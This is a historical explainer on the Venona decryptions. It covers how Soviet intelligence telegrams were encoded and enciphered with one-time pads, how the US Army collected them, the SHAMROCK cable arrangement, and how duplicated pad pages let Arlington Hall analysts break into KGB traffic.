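# Codebreaking of clandestine traffic and the Venona decryptions

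## What clandestine traffic is and how it was enciphered

Clandestine traffic consists of the messages an intelligence service uses to run its secret agents. Venona was the American and British effort to decrypt Soviet telegrams of the 1940s. It began in 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. By the time it closed in 1980, its analysts had recovered at least some text from about 3,000 telegrams. Many of these concerned Soviet espionage in the United States, including the theft of information about the atomic bomb. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took over Arlington Hall's work, released the first translations in 1995.

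### Two layers of messages

A headquarters that runs spies abroad has to tell its officers by correspondence what it wants to know and whom they may recruit, and it needs to hear soon if something has gone wrong. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of documents that the NSA and the CIA published jointly, describes a handful of professional Soviet officers in wartime America who sent reports to Moscow and passed Moscow's orders and questions on to agents. Robert Louis Benson's public history for the NSA, *The Venona Story*, lists telegrams about proposed recruits, passwords for meetings, payments to agents and the photographing of secret documents.

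The stolen documents were far too bulky to telegraph, so couriers carried most of them to Moscow in the diplomatic pouch, as film or paper. In one telegram, the New York station told Moscow that it held fifty-six rolls of film from an agent with the cover name ROBERT and that a courier would bring them. Readers of such telegrams therefore learn more about how a service manages its spies than about what the spies stole.

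The messages fall into two layers. Headquarters-to-station traffic passes between the service's central office and its officers abroad, and handler-to-agent traffic passes between those officers and the people who spy for them. In wartime America, the Soviet services handled much of their communication with agents in person, which left no telegrams to intercept. Elizabeth Bentley, an American who carried material for the KGB and looked after some of its agents, dealt in person with a Soviet superior she knew only as "Bill".

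Venona decrypted traffic between headquarters and stations. British decrypts of messages of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, included many from both layers, because Abwehr agents in the field often had their own radios. Soviet missions in the United States normally used the commercial telegraph. Missions in several American cities also had secret transmitters, but Benson and Warner think that the services kept them for emergencies; apart from traffic with Latin America, their wartime transmissions were usually tests.

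If an agent has his own radio and cipher, breaking that cipher mainly exposes his own messages. A station's telegrams to headquarters describe many agents, including some who may never have used a cipher, so breaking them can expose many people at once. On 2 September 1944 the New York station sent Moscow a telegram listing new cover names for more than a dozen people. One was Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of spies in New York, whose cover name changed from ANTENNA to LIBERAL.

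### The Soviet services and their cover names

Two Soviet organisations did most of the spying that appears in Venona. The KGB was the foreign intelligence arm of state security, and the GRU was the intelligence directorate of the army's General Staff. The navy had a smaller service, the Naval GRU. The name "KGB" is an anachronism for the 1940s, when the organisation was called the NKVD, then the NKGB, among other names. American historians generally use "KGB" throughout, as Hatch (2022) does in *Venona* for ease of understanding.

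Each service worked abroad from residencies, stations that it hid inside ordinary Soviet offices. The KGB residency in New York used the consulate, the Soviet trade mission and the Soviet news agency TASS as cover. Its chief, the resident, passed as a vice-consul. The KGB also had residencies in Washington and San Francisco. Telegrams from New York were usually signed with the resident's cover name and addressed to VIKTOR, the cover name of Lieutenant General Pavel Fitin, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate.

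Officers with a post in a Soviet mission were called "legals". "Illegals" lived under false identities, with no visible link to any Soviet office and no diplomatic immunity. The senior KGB illegal in the United States, Iskhak Akhmerov, worked under cover as a clothier. Bentley knew him as "Bill", and his cover name in the telegrams was first MER and later ALBERT.

Cover names were a protection inside the text, in case somebody got through the cipher. They replaced the names of places and institutions as well as people:

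| Cover name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KAPITAN | President Roosevelt |
| BANK | US State Department |
| ARSENAL | US War Department |
| ENORMOZ | the American atomic bomb project |
| BABYLON | San Francisco |

Having a cover name does not prove that someone was a spy. Roosevelt had one, as did other public figures with no connection to espionage, while some people appear under their real names. Some cover names hid identities better than others. KAPITAN was easy to guess from context, and the KGB gave its agent Boris Moros, a Hollywood music producer, the name FROST, which is *moroz* in Russian. Other names appear only once or twice in the surviving text, and no one has been able to identify the people behind them.

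The telegrams also use professional slang. Agents are "probationers", members of the American Communist Party are "fellow countrymen", and a false life story is a "legend". To put an agent "on ice" is to stop using him for a while. The KGB and the GRU call each other "the neighbours".

### Code first, then cipher

A code replaces whole words or phrases with numbers or other symbols, while a cipher transforms letters or digits without regard to their meaning. The Soviet systems used both, first encoding a message and then enciphering the result.

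Cecil Phillips, an Arlington Hall codebreaker, explains the clerk's procedure in an essay that Benson and Warner print. The clerk first looked up each word or common phrase of the message in a codebook, which worked like a dictionary, and wrote down the corresponding four-digit number, called a code group. The resulting string of digits was meaningless without the codebook.

A codebook on its own is weak, because it stays in service for years and the same word normally produces the same number throughout. With enough messages, an analyst can see which numbers are common and which tend to appear together, and work towards their meanings much as one learns foreign vocabulary from context.

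So the clerk enciphered the code groups as well. He took a pad of printed random digits, known as additive key, and added them to the code groups digit by digit. The usual method drops the carry, so 8 plus 6 gives 4. In an invented example, if the code group for a word is 3817 and the next four digits on the pad are 5649, the clerk sends 8456. The receiving clerk, who has the same pad page, subtracts 5649 without borrowing, gets 3817 and looks it up in his codebook. The next time the word occurs, the sending clerk adds different key digits, so the telegram contains a different number.

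Each pad page held sixty groups of five digits, or 300 digits, enough for at most 75 code groups. The clerk used the pages in order, always starting at the top left-hand corner, and put the page number in the message, more or less concealed, so that the recipient could find the right page. New pads reached the missions in sealed packets by pouch. Sender and receiver were supposed to use each page for only one message, which is why the system is called a one-time pad.

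Five groups of users each had their own codebook: the KGB, the GRU, the Naval GRU, the ordinary diplomats and the trade officials, who mostly dealt with American war supplies. Phillips thinks the codebooks were changed periodically more for vocabulary and convenience than for security. There was some sense in this, because if the pad is secure, an enemy who has the codebook still cannot recover the code groups to look up in it. After Finnish troops found scorched codebooks in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo in June 1941, the KGB kept using the compromised book until late 1943.

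### Why a proper one-time pad cannot be broken

The Soviets did not invent the pad. Young's *A Perfect Cipher* credits it to Frank Miller in 1882 and, independently, to Gilbert Vernam and Joseph Mauborgne in 1917. Mauborgne was the US Army's Chief Signal Officer by 1940. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained mathematically why the pad works in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which published material from his earlier confidential report.

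Shannon starts with an eavesdropper who can give each possible message a rough probability before intercepting anything. If intercepting the enciphered text changes none of these probabilities, the eavesdropper has learned nothing about the content, and Shannon calls this perfect secrecy. He assumes that the eavesdropper has unlimited time and labour, knows how the system works, and lacks only the key.

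The invented example shows how a pad achieves this. The eavesdropper has 8456. If the code group was 3817, the key was 5649; if it was 0000, the key was 8456; and if it was 9999, the key was 9567. For each of the 10,000 possible code groups, exactly one key turns it into 8456. If the key is random, all 10,000 keys are equally likely, so seeing 8456 doesn't make any code group more likely than it was before. The same is true of a whole message. Someone who tried every possible key would end up with every possible telegram of that length, including one that sets a meeting for Tuesday and one that sets it for Thursday, and would have no way to tell which was sent.

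Ordinary ciphers lack this property even when they have an enormous number of keys. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculates that about thirty letters of enciphered English are normally enough to leave only one sensible solution. Because the same key must decipher the whole text and language is full of regularities, nearly every wrong key soon produces gibberish. A pad uses a new key digit for each digit of the message, so a wrong guess at one digit is never contradicted by the others.

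The guarantee holds under four conditions:

- **The key must be random.** If there is a pattern in the digits, some keys are likelier than others, and an analyst who works out how the manufacturer made them may be able to make them himself.
- **The key must be secret.** Only the sender and the receiver may have the page.
- **The key must be as long as the message.** A shorter one has to start again before the message ends. Vernam's original machine had this defect: its key was on a loop of paper tape.
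- **The key must be used once.** Two messages under the same stretch of key can be compared with each other, and the argument about equally likely keys fails for the pair.

The classified history that Benson and Phillips wrote for the NSA (1995) lists three ways to break a one-time pad system: obtain the pads, reproduce the method that generated them, or find key that somebody has misused or reused. The Americans had already broken one German diplomatic system that used one-time pads, so they knew that calling a system a one-time pad did not make it secure. Venona was a case of reuse, because the Soviet centre that made the pads had printed some pages twice.

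A perfectly secret cipher uses up a digit of key for every digit of message, and all of that key has to reach the recipient beforehand by a route the enemy cannot intercept. Shannon thought such systems had a place in correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where the number of possible messages is small, but that the amount of key they need was a disadvantage for large correspondence. The Soviet services had a large correspondence, with the KGB residency in New York alone sending nearly 1,300 telegrams to Moscow in 1942. The same type of pad also had to cover the far heavier trade traffic.

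A pad also doesn't hide from an eavesdropper that a telegram was sent, when it was sent, or how long it was. Shannon's answer to a purist who objected to this was to send enciphered blanks when there was nothing to say. Soviet telegrams also carried an address, but it revealed little because trade messages went to the trade ministry and everything else, including the spies' messages, appeared to be for the Foreign Ministry.

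### Venona in outline

The main dates come from the NSA's public history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 1943 | Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, starts work on the Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall |
| 31 July 1946 | Meredith Gardner, the project's principal translator, extracts a phrase from a KGB telegram of August 1944 |
| 20 December 1946 | Gardner breaks into a KGB telegram that names leading scientists on the atomic bomb project |
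| October 1948 | Robert Lamphere of the FBI begins regular liaison with Gardner |
| 1 October 1980 | The project ends |
| July 1995 | The first public release: 49 translations, on atomic espionage |

Official accounts disagree about the first success. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short overview in an NSA anniversary series, dates Gardner's first reading of a message to February 1946. Benson's dates are more reliable, since he worked from the project's own files, gives the day, and is the first source the overview cites. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as reading a message, since Gardner read a phrase in July and most of a message by December.

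The name "Venona" came into use only in the 1960s, after the earlier names JADE, BRIDE and DRUG. It covers telegrams sent between 1940 and 1948 that share a flaw in their encipherment but have no common date, origin or subject. The figure of about 3,000 counts every message with even a fragmentary translation, and these messages are a small part of what the Soviet services sent. Except on the link between Canberra and Moscow, the codebreakers read none of the telegrams until long after they were sent.

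## Collecting messages that nobody can yet read

A codebreaker can read a telegram years later only if somebody copied it when it was sent. The US Army began copying Soviet telegrams regularly in 1939, but its codebreakers put them aside until Gene Grabeel started work on them in February 1943.

### How the Army got its copies

The Army had already failed once to read Soviet messages. In 1930 and 1931 Hamilton Fish, a congressman investigating Communist propaganda, subpoenaed the telegrams of Amtorg, a Soviet trading company, from the American cable companies. He gave them to the Navy, which could not read them and passed them to the Army, which also failed. Major D. M. Crawford, who ran the Army's codebreaking unit, concluded that only long, painstaking analysis, not sporadic attempts, had any chance of success. The classified history that Benson and Phillips wrote for the NSA (1995) records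 his remarks and is the main source for what the Army did next.

Cable companies such as RCA also sent telegrams over commercial radio circuits, which an Army station with a suitable receiver could intercept. From 1939 the Army collected the diplomatic traffic of most foreign governments this way. A station at Fort Sam Houston in Texas, staffed by about eleven enlisted men, copied most of the Soviet traffic.

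The Army also photographed telegrams inside the companies' offices. In January 1940 David Sarnoff, the chief executive of RCA and a reserve officer in the Army's Signal Corps, agreed to host a Signal Corps officer for six months, officially for "a course of study". The officer, Earle F. Cook, later recalled that the course was a cover and that "looking over the traffic was what I was there for". RCA gave him a secure room and photographic equipment in Washington. The Army ran a similar operation in New York and possibly another in San Francisco. Photographs were exact copies, without the errors a radio operator could make by mishearing, and they captured telegrams sent by teleprinter, which the Army's stations could not copy. The Cryptologic Almanac overview dates the companies' cooperation to 1939, but Sarnoff's letter suggests that RCA's began in 1940.

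Benson and Phillips sampled the KGB and GRU messages that survive from 1940 and 1941 and found the coverage extensive but erratic. Army stations picked up the New York KGB residency's traffic throughout 1941, while the photographers copied it mostly in January and in the last few months of the year. For the GRU in Washington, both methods worked best between January and August 1941. The Army intercepted very little traffic from San Francisco or Los Angeles. The KGB sent nothing from Washington until 1943, because the New York residency handled that station's telegrams.

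After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States imposed censorship on international communications and required the companies to give the censor a copy of every message. This closed the gaps in collection for some weeks, but the supply of Soviet telegrams dropped off at the end of January 1942 and did not recover until mid-May. There were shorter gaps later in the year. The NSA historians could not explain the gaps. They presume that the Army had cut back its interception and photography because censorship looked more dependable, and so had no second copy when the censor's copies stopped coming. Several hundred KGB and GRU messages from 1942 are missing as a result. The loss also hampered work on the surviving telegrams, because the codebreakers' method depended on comparing messages.

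By late 1942 the censor was supplying nearly every message that passed between the United States and Moscow. The Army also kept intercepting some traffic on routes that bypassed America, such as Moscow to Tokyo. Even so, Benson and Phillips estimate that in February 1943 Arlington Hall held much less than half of what the Soviet missions had sent since 1939.

### From one pile to five systems

Grabeel's first colleague was Leonard Zubko, a young lieutenant who had trained as an engineer and knew Russian. Their only instructions were to keep the work secret. They began by sorting several filing cabinets of telegrams by date and by "lane", the route between two stations.

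The analysts could read the route, date, serial number and address on the outside of each telegram. They could also study the indicator, the group of digits that showed the recipient which pad page to use. Zubko saw that the addresses divided the collected messages between the trade ministry and the Foreign Ministry, with trade accounting for almost 75 per cent.

The Japanese unknowingly helped, because Arlington Hall could read the cipher their military attachés used. On 29 January 1943, three days before Grabeel and Zubko started, it translated a message from Tokyo telling the attachés in Berlin and Helsinki what the Japanese had learned about Soviet diplomatic and commercial codes. They had distinguished at least five systems, including all those that later became part of Venona, but hadn't solved any. They had also noticed that certain digits in the first group of a trade message gave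 the message's length and the pad page. The NSA historians think this message may have prompted the Army to start when it did.

Around March 1943 the project abruptly stopped and Zubko left Arlington Hall in a hurry. Nobody the historians interviewed could say why. According to one story Phillips heard, Zubko had become too friendly with Geoffrey Stevens, the British liaison officer. The Army was hiding its Soviet work from the British, yet it had put Grabeel and Zubko in the same room as Stevens, where they talked in whispers.

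Work resumed in about April under Ferdinand Coudert, a lawyer with a Harvard degree in Slavic studies. In one week that September his unit received 4,000 messages, of which 865 were trade, 300 were diplomatic and 800 were in plain Russian. The rest had not yet been classified. His staff wrote each telegram's indicator and length on its face and filed it by system, lane and number. He also had unrelated material, such as Greek diplomatic telegrams, sent to his unit so the clerks who distributed the traffic would not guess he was working on Russian.

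Coudert's unit used differences in the indicators and other outward features to split the Foreign Ministry group further. Mary Boake, a former schoolteacher, studied one system that appeared on twenty-four lanes, but only the lane between Washington and Moscow carried enough messages to work with. She gave up after five reports without a result, and the system later proved to be the Naval GRU's. Carrie Berry, another former teacher, also got no results from a system that turned out to be the GRU's. The trade system was the largest, followed by the ordinary diplomats' system and then the KGB's.

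The sorting showed how many systems there were some years before anyone could be sure who used them. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a later chapter of the same history, includes Meredith Gardner's memory of overhearing colleagues describe the third system as that of "the Russian secret police" before anyone could read it. Benson and Phillips can't say how those colleagues knew. The most likely source is Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945, because a codebreaker from Arlington Hall interviewed him and his account implied that at least one of the "diplomatic" systems carried intelligence messages. Gardner considered the KGB identification confirmed only in April 1948, based on a telegram from Moscow to Canberra.

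Each of the five systems had its own codebook, so the codebreakers had to count code groups separately for each. But they had to store the messages from all five together and compare them, because a pad page used for a trade message might also have been used for a KGB message.

### Keeping it or throwing it away

In 1943 nobody knew whether any of this traffic would ever be readable. The Army kept it because of a policy set by Colonel Carter Clarke, who oversaw signals intelligence for the General Staff. In June 1942 the Navy had given up diplomatic codebreaking to concentrate on German and Japanese naval systems, and the Army wondered whether to drop neutral and allied traffic too. Clarke told Arlington Hall to keep collecting from every important target. He wanted the American delegation at a future peace conference to know the other delegations' private aims. Arlington Hall read no KGB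 telegram until after the conferences at Yalta and Potsdam, too late to serve that purpose.

The store eventually held some 700,000 messages in 1,391 boxes. The translations fill four boxes, and only about one message in 230 yielded any readable text. The useful messages would have been hard to pick out in advance. The trade telegrams listed American war supplies and contained little that the Americans didn't already know, so an archivist short of space would have discarded them first. Codebreakers later used those telegrams to break into the KGB's messages.

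The British made the opposite choice. Their codebreaking organisation, now called GCHQ, had concluded before 1941 that Soviet diplomatic messages used one-time pads, and it abandoned research on them. Germany's invasion in June 1941 then made the Soviet Union an ally. The Soviet embassy in London also had its own radio link with Moscow, so collecting all its traffic required receivers and operators needed for the war against Germany.

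John Tiltman, one of GCHQ's most senior codebreakers, had the stored telegrams destroyed. In a 1979 interview with the NSA, he recalled a whole room of unsorted telegrams that his staff could do nothing with, and said "we just threw the lot away". He said they regretted it afterwards. Phillips had heard the same admission in 1946, when he spent six months at GCHQ and learned how little London traffic it had.

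The date of the destruction is uncertain. Hugh Alexander, a later head of cryptanalytic research at GCHQ, dated the order to stop work and destroy the material to 1941 or 1942. Until July 1945, by his account, GCHQ continued to destroy Soviet diplomatic traffic or did not intercept it. An American liaison officer reported in August 1945 that the British had only a few months' worth of traffic, and even that was an overestimate.

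Given what GCHQ believed, the decision was reasonable, since there is no point in storing messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. But GCHQ could not check whether the pads were used properly in traffic it had never sorted. Arlington Hall found the first signs of reused key in October 1943, but it did not tell the British about its work on these messages until the autumn of 1945. If it had told them sooner, GCHQ would have had a reason to keep the messages still coming in.

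In a footnote, the NSA historians speculate that the KGB may have arranged the destruction. William Weisband, a KGB agent, arrived at Arlington Hall in about October 1944 and soon toured the Russian section. They suggest that if the KGB had people in the British services who could bring about the destruction, Weisband could have warned Moscow that some of the traffic was breakable. They offer no evidence that the KGB had such people. The theory also fails if Tiltman emptied the room in 1941 or 1942, because Arlington Hall did not yet have a Russian section for Weisband to visit. Tiltman's own explanation was that the room was full of paper nobody could use, which would explain the destruction without KGB involvement.

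Some London traffic did survive, and it became readable because Sweden had kept its own intercepts. In *HASP*, a long online essay on wartime Soviet radio messages, Percy relays the account of Christopher Andrew, the authorised historian of the British Security Service, MI5. After requests in 1960, the Swedes handed over copies of wartime GRU telegrams between Stockholm and Moscow. Some had used the same one-time pads as unbroken messages between London and Moscow, and the British read all or part of 178 GRU messages from March 1940 to April 1942. Percy complains, with some justice, that Andrew does not make clear whether these were printed pads or an emergency system that took its key from an ordinary book. In either case, telegrams of no obvious use to Sweden helped the British read London traffic twenty years later. Agencies today similarly store encrypted data in the hope of eventually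 decrypting it.

### The cable arrangement after the war

The end of wartime censorship in 1945 threatened the Army's best source of telegrams, so the Army asked the telegraph companies to keep supplying them voluntarily. The companies had legal advice that this would be unlawful in peacetime, but their representatives agreed on condition that the Attorney General personally assured them of protection from lawsuits. The arrangement, which was given the code name SHAMROCK, passed from the Army to the NSA and lasted thirty years.

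Most of what is publicly known about SHAMROCK comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. At a public session on 6 November, the Church Committee (1975) described how the three companies had taken part. RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the NSA the great majority of their international messages, and the NSA picked out those of foreign intelligence targets. Western Union International sorted its own messages and handed over only those of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. The companies had understood from the start that the government would use only the messages of foreign targets. They chose to keep no documents about the arrangement, and the only surviving government papers concerned discussions in 1947 and 1949.

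In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Church Committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. The wartime photographers had copied foreign governments' telegrams, but in peacetime RCA and ITT also supplied those of private customers, who had no reason to suspect that an intelligence agency was receiving their messages. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) therefore treated SHAMROCK as a question of citizens' rights, alongside the NSA's "watch lists" of names.

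Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme on 15 May 1975, while Congress was investigating. Two years later a Justice Department review concluded that the programme had broken the wiretapping laws. The reviewers put less blame on the agencies than on the presidents and Congresses that had given them so much discretion for thirty-five years.

Congress responded to the wider scandal with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Democracy Now! traces directly to the Church Committee's work. The Act created a special court and required the government to get the court's approval for most electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States, so an informal promise to a cable company was no longer enough. Congress has amended the Act many times since.

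## Finding the reused one-time pad pages

Arlington Hall's store of telegrams proved worth keeping because the Soviet centre that made the one-time pads had printed about 35,000 pages twice. The codebreakers found the first signs of reuse in October 1943 and took another year to find duplicated pages in the KGB's own messages.

### The duplicated pages

There should be only two copies of a pad, one for a station abroad and one for the Moscow office it corresponds with. The Soviet centre printed a second pair of copies of some pads and gave that pair to different users. In Benson and Phillips's example, one pair goes to the KGB in New York and its headquarters, and the other to the Soviet Government Purchasing Commission in Washington and the trade ministry. The clerks used each page only once, as instructed, but the KGB's clerk had no way of knowing that a clerk in another city was adding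 the same digits to telegrams about machine parts.

The figure of 35,000 pages comes from the Cryptologic Almanac overview. At fifty pages to a pad, it is equivalent to 700 pads.

The telegrams show with certainty that pad pages were duplicated. Analysts found several thousand pages that two messages shared but none that three messages shared. If careless clerks had reused pages, one would expect some to turn up three or four times. In about half the cases, the two copies also had different page numbers, which is hard to explain if a clerk had gone back to a page he had already used.

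The reason for the second printing is an inference. Benson and Phillips think the centre made the extra sets some time after Germany invaded in June 1941, "probably" because of the rapid German advance. The overview presents the German advance as the established cause and adds that the centre sent the duplicates to distant users to reduce the risk. It cites no Soviet document or witness for either claim, and one of its three sources is Benson and Phillips's history.

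Gouzenko, the GRU defector, could not settle the question. He told Frank Rowlett, a senior officer at Arlington Hall, that the KGB made the pads for the whole Soviet government. He believed it used a machine that picked digits at random with small balls, but he knew nothing more about the process.

A separate oddity in the trade telegrams gives the wartime explanation some support. In early 1942, if a message needed more than one page of key but less than three, trade clerks enciphered the first page of text normally and then used the same key backwards, digit by digit, for the second. Cecil Phillips worked this out in July 1945, after his colleagues had long thought it was some local form of reuse. It affected about 4,000 pages. Clerks who stretched their key like this were probably short of pads, and a centre that couldn't keep up with demand would have had a motive to print pages twice.

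### Hallock's ten thousand telegrams

Codebreakers attacking an additive cipher routinely look for reused key. In October 1942 the Japanese attaché in Helsinki reported that the Finns had stopped studying one major Soviet system, possibly a military one, because they had no telegrams with identical key. After a summer of sorting, Coudert's section still had no result. In the autumn of 1943 it borrowed several experienced analysts, including Lieutenant Richard Hallock, who in civilian life studied cuneiform texts at the University of Chicago.

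Hallock probably started the search that followed. Arlington Hall's IBM section punched the first and last five groups of 10,000 trade telegrams onto cards so that machines could match telegrams with the same digits. Message openings were a sensible place to look because Soviet clerks always began at the top of a pad page, and trade officials tended to begin their telegrams in the same few ways. Two telegrams with the same key and the same opening words would have identical enciphered openings.

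Coudert reported on 8 October 1943 that the runs were complete. A week later another report described "unmistakable depth for pairs of messages". Depth is the codebreakers' term for messages that share a key. Phillips, who later reconstructed the episode from papers and conversations, mentions "seven long hits". The usual figures for the test, 10,000 telegrams and seven matches, therefore appear in the NSA's history, although seven may be the number of long matches only.

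Chance cannot explain the seven matches. Ten thousand telegrams make about 50 million pairs. Benson and Phillips do not state how many groups had to agree, so this estimate uses a lenient threshold of two. If the key is random, two given five-digit groups in one telegram will match the corresponding groups in another once in 10 billion times. The expected number of accidental matches in the whole collection is therefore 50 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.005. Counting a match in any two of the ten punched groups raises it only to about 0.2. A match in a single group would not have indicated reuse, because about 500 pairs should agree by accident in any one position.

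The repetitive openings alone cannot explain the matches, because enciphering them with different key would have hidden the repetition. The calculation assumes that the matching groups were enciphered text, but the first group of a trade telegram was the indicator, which was not random.

Frank Lewis and Lieutenant Karl Elmquist, two more of the borrowed analysts, then examined the telegrams sent just before and after the seven pairs and found that many of those were also in depth. The card run had presumably missed them because their opening words differed, so the shared key did not produce identical digits. The reuse therefore extended over runs of pages, and an analyst who found one match should check the neighbouring telegrams.

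The participants disagreed about who had made the discovery. Gene Grabeel remembered Lewis finding the first matches, while Phillips credits Hallock with the first matches and Lewis and Elmquist with seeing how far the reuse extended. Carrie Berry and Elmquist also have claims to the discovery. In its text, the NSA's public history credits Hallock and dates his discovery to October, but its chronology gives November.

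Whoever deserves the credit was also lucky in the choice of telegrams. Nearly all of them were sent between Washington and Moscow in 1942 and early 1943. Phillips thinks the same test on trade messages from mid-1943 to mid-1944 would have found nothing.

The discovery changed the section's standing. It had thirty permanent staff by mid-November, and Coudert expected a hundred by the end of January. Captain William Smith, an encyclopedia editor before the war, replaced him as head on 22 November. Smith suspended work on the other systems until July 1944 to concentrate on trade messages, where the matches were. He also had the telegrams listed in the order the clerks had enciphered them, with a number for each presumed pad, which made it easier to follow a match from one page to the next.

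### What a depth of two gives away

Two messages under the same key are useful because subtracting one from the other removes the key. In this example, two clerks use the same four digits of key, adding without carrying:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 0950 | 3312 |
| Key | 7486 | 7486 |
| Digits sent | 7336 | 0798 |

An analyst who has only the transmitted digits can subtract 0798 from 7336, again digit by digit and without borrowing, and get 7648. Subtracting the code group 3312 from the code group 0950 also gives 7648. The analyst still doesn't know either code group, but now knows the difference between them, which is the same whatever the key was.

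The next step is a crib, a guess at part of the text. Suppose the analyst guesses that message A has the code group 0950 at this point. Subtracting 7648 from 0950 gives 3312, which must be the group in message B if the guess is right. If 3312 often occurs in that position, the guess is more likely to be right. A wrong guess of 0951 would give 3313 for message B, which might be a rare group or one that the Soviets never used. If 0950 is right, subtracting it from 7336 gives the key, 7486.

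Any of 10,000 pairs of code groups could produce the difference 7648, one pair for each group that message A might contain. Arlington Hall had no codebook for the trade system, so its analysts could not tell whether a result made sense.

A third message on the same page would help a lot, because every guess would then have to produce plausible groups in two other messages instead of one. Most codebreakers of the time assumed they needed more than two messages. Coudert wrote in November 1943 that some other means would have to be found "to achieve an adequate depth". Hallock spent months looking for a page used three times but never found one. An attack that the section finished in March 1944 also failed.

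Burton Phillips, another of the borrowed analysts, concluded that the first two digits of a trade indicator were digits of key, which trade clerks habitually copied from the second group on the pad page. Subtracting them from the group enciphered with that part of the key revealed two digits of code.

In long messages, which clerks sent in parts of about 240 groups, these two digits followed a pattern from one part to the next. Genevieve Feinstein, who became the section's senior cryptanalyst, suggested that each part began with a reference to the part before. The reference turned out to be the previous telegram's external number, which anyone holding that telegram could read. This gave the analysts an almost certain crib for the first four groups of every part after the first.

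They also found that the thousand code groups for numbers followed a self-checking pattern, so they could recognise one at sight. If only those thousand groups out of 10,000 fit the pattern, a wrong guess will produce a fitting group about one time in ten, and four in a row about once in 10,000. When two telegrams in depth both opened with numbers, a crib in one could therefore be tested strictly by checking whether it produced fitting groups in the other.

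With these cribs, the section could also work on telegrams it had not yet matched with any others. It subtracted the predicted code from a telegram's enciphered opening to get the key that must have been at the top of the pad page used. It did this for large numbers of trade telegrams and punched the results onto cards as an index, which it called the Hypothetical Additive Bank.

### The indicator change of 1 May 1944

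On 25 April 1944, KGB headquarters ordered its residencies to change how they told the recipient which pad page they had used. Until then, clerks had disguised a two-digit page number and put it near the end of the telegram. From 1 May, they were to copy the first five-digit group on the pad page, unaltered, at the start of the telegram and begin enciphering with the second group. At the end, they were to add the next unused group of key, also unaltered.

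This would have been harmless with a properly made pad, because the exposed groups are random digits that hide no text and reveal nothing about the rest of the page. But when a page had been duplicated, an analyst could now look for the same exposed groups in other users' messages. Phillips ranks this change second, after the duplicate printing, among the things the KGB cryptographers did that helped his work.

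Nobody at the NSA knows why the KGB made the change. Benson and Phillips wonder whether a warning from Washington about American codebreaking prompted it, but admit that the change makes little sense as a security measure.

For about six months, Arlington Hall could not work out the new indicator. Berry and others tried the usual method of subtracting one group of the message from another, without success. In late September or early October, Phillips and Lucille Campbell took up the problem part-time. Phillips was nineteen, had left university after two years of chemistry, and had joined the section on the day the change took effect. He and Campbell studied how the digits in the messages were distributed.

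Feinstein reviewed Phillips and Campbell's results in mid-November. She knew from Hallock's work on the trade messages that Soviet key had certain recurring biases. Their figures looked to her like key, and she proposed comparing the KGB telegrams with the index of trade key. If a KGB telegram began with an unaltered group from a duplicated page, the same group might already be on an index card.

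Katurah McDonald and two clerks made the comparison. A match on one five-digit group could be chance, because an index of 10,000 pages would contain any given group by accident about one time in ten. But the trade cribs had also yielded the key that came next on the page, so the clerks could test a match by trying that key on the rest of the KGB telegram's opening. They soon began to find the same code phrases at the start of one New York telegram after another, whereas the wrong key would have left a different jumble each time. Within a few days the section had found several hundred pages that had each been used for both a KGB telegram and another message.

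In the same month, two Americans in Stockholm were questioning Finnish codebreakers who had fled to Sweden. The Finns told them that Soviet diplomatic codes were unbreakable because the Soviets used each block of key only once.

Sources divide the credit for the November discovery differently. The Cryptologic Almanac overview credits Feinstein alone with working out that the KGB was sending key in clear. The NSA's public history mentions only Phillips in its main text, for observations that "led to a fundamental break", but its chronology lists Phillips, Feinstein and Campbell together. In Benson and Phillips's account, which is the most detailed and convincing, Phillips and Campbell did the counting, and Feinstein recognised what it meant and suggested the test. Phillips supplied the technical parts of that history and could have claimed the decisive step, but he credited it to Feinstein.

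Some of Meredith Gardner's notes put the break in February 1945, but Benson moved it to November 1944 based on Phillips's memory and the section's papers.

A matched page was still only a depth of two, so the analysts needed to predict trade text well beyond the opening. Samuel Chew, a former professor of English who joined the section in April 1945, noticed that many trade telegrams listed goods and quantities in a regular order, with sums that checked the figures. An analyst could guess what kind of item came next and test some of the numbers by addition. Every correct guess gave a few more digits of key, which also removed the cipher from that part of the KGB telegram on the twin page.

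Benson and Phillips report that some veterans considered this the most important contribution to the break. Luckily, most of the New York KGB telegrams that had a match were paired with trade telegrams from Washington to Moscow, which had the most predictable text.

### How much became readable

By the end of 1944 the section held about 150,000 telegrams and had found reused key in 10 per cent of them. Only about 2 per cent of the telegrams it collected over the next five years contained reused key. The centre had printed a limited number of duplicates, and the Soviet offices were using them up.

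The shares of KGB telegrams usually given as readable vary much more:

| KGB telegrams to Moscow | Readable |
|---|---|
| From New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| From New York, 1943 | 15% |
| From New York, 1944 | 49% |
| From Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |

For New York in 1942, 1.8 per cent is about 23 telegrams, counting those that yielded only fragments.

The shares rose and fell mainly with the supply of duplicated pages. A KGB telegram could become readable only if its pad page had a duplicate, another clerk had used that duplicate, and the Army had a copy of that clerk's telegram. Benson and Phillips date the exploitable messages from 1942 to 1946, with few at either end. The two copies of a page could be used years apart. KGB telegrams between Canberra and Moscow from 1945 to 1948 matched telegrams between Washington and Moscow from 1943.

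Duplication explains only part of the difference between the years. The Army's collection for 1942 has gaps, and each missing telegram might have used the same pad pages as one that survives. New York's messages also used the Petsamo codebook until late 1943, and the analysts did not break into messages in that code until December 1953. The indicator change, by contrast, helped the analysts, because from May 1944 every New York telegram began with a group of key that they could look up.

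## Rebuilding the codebook and reading the text

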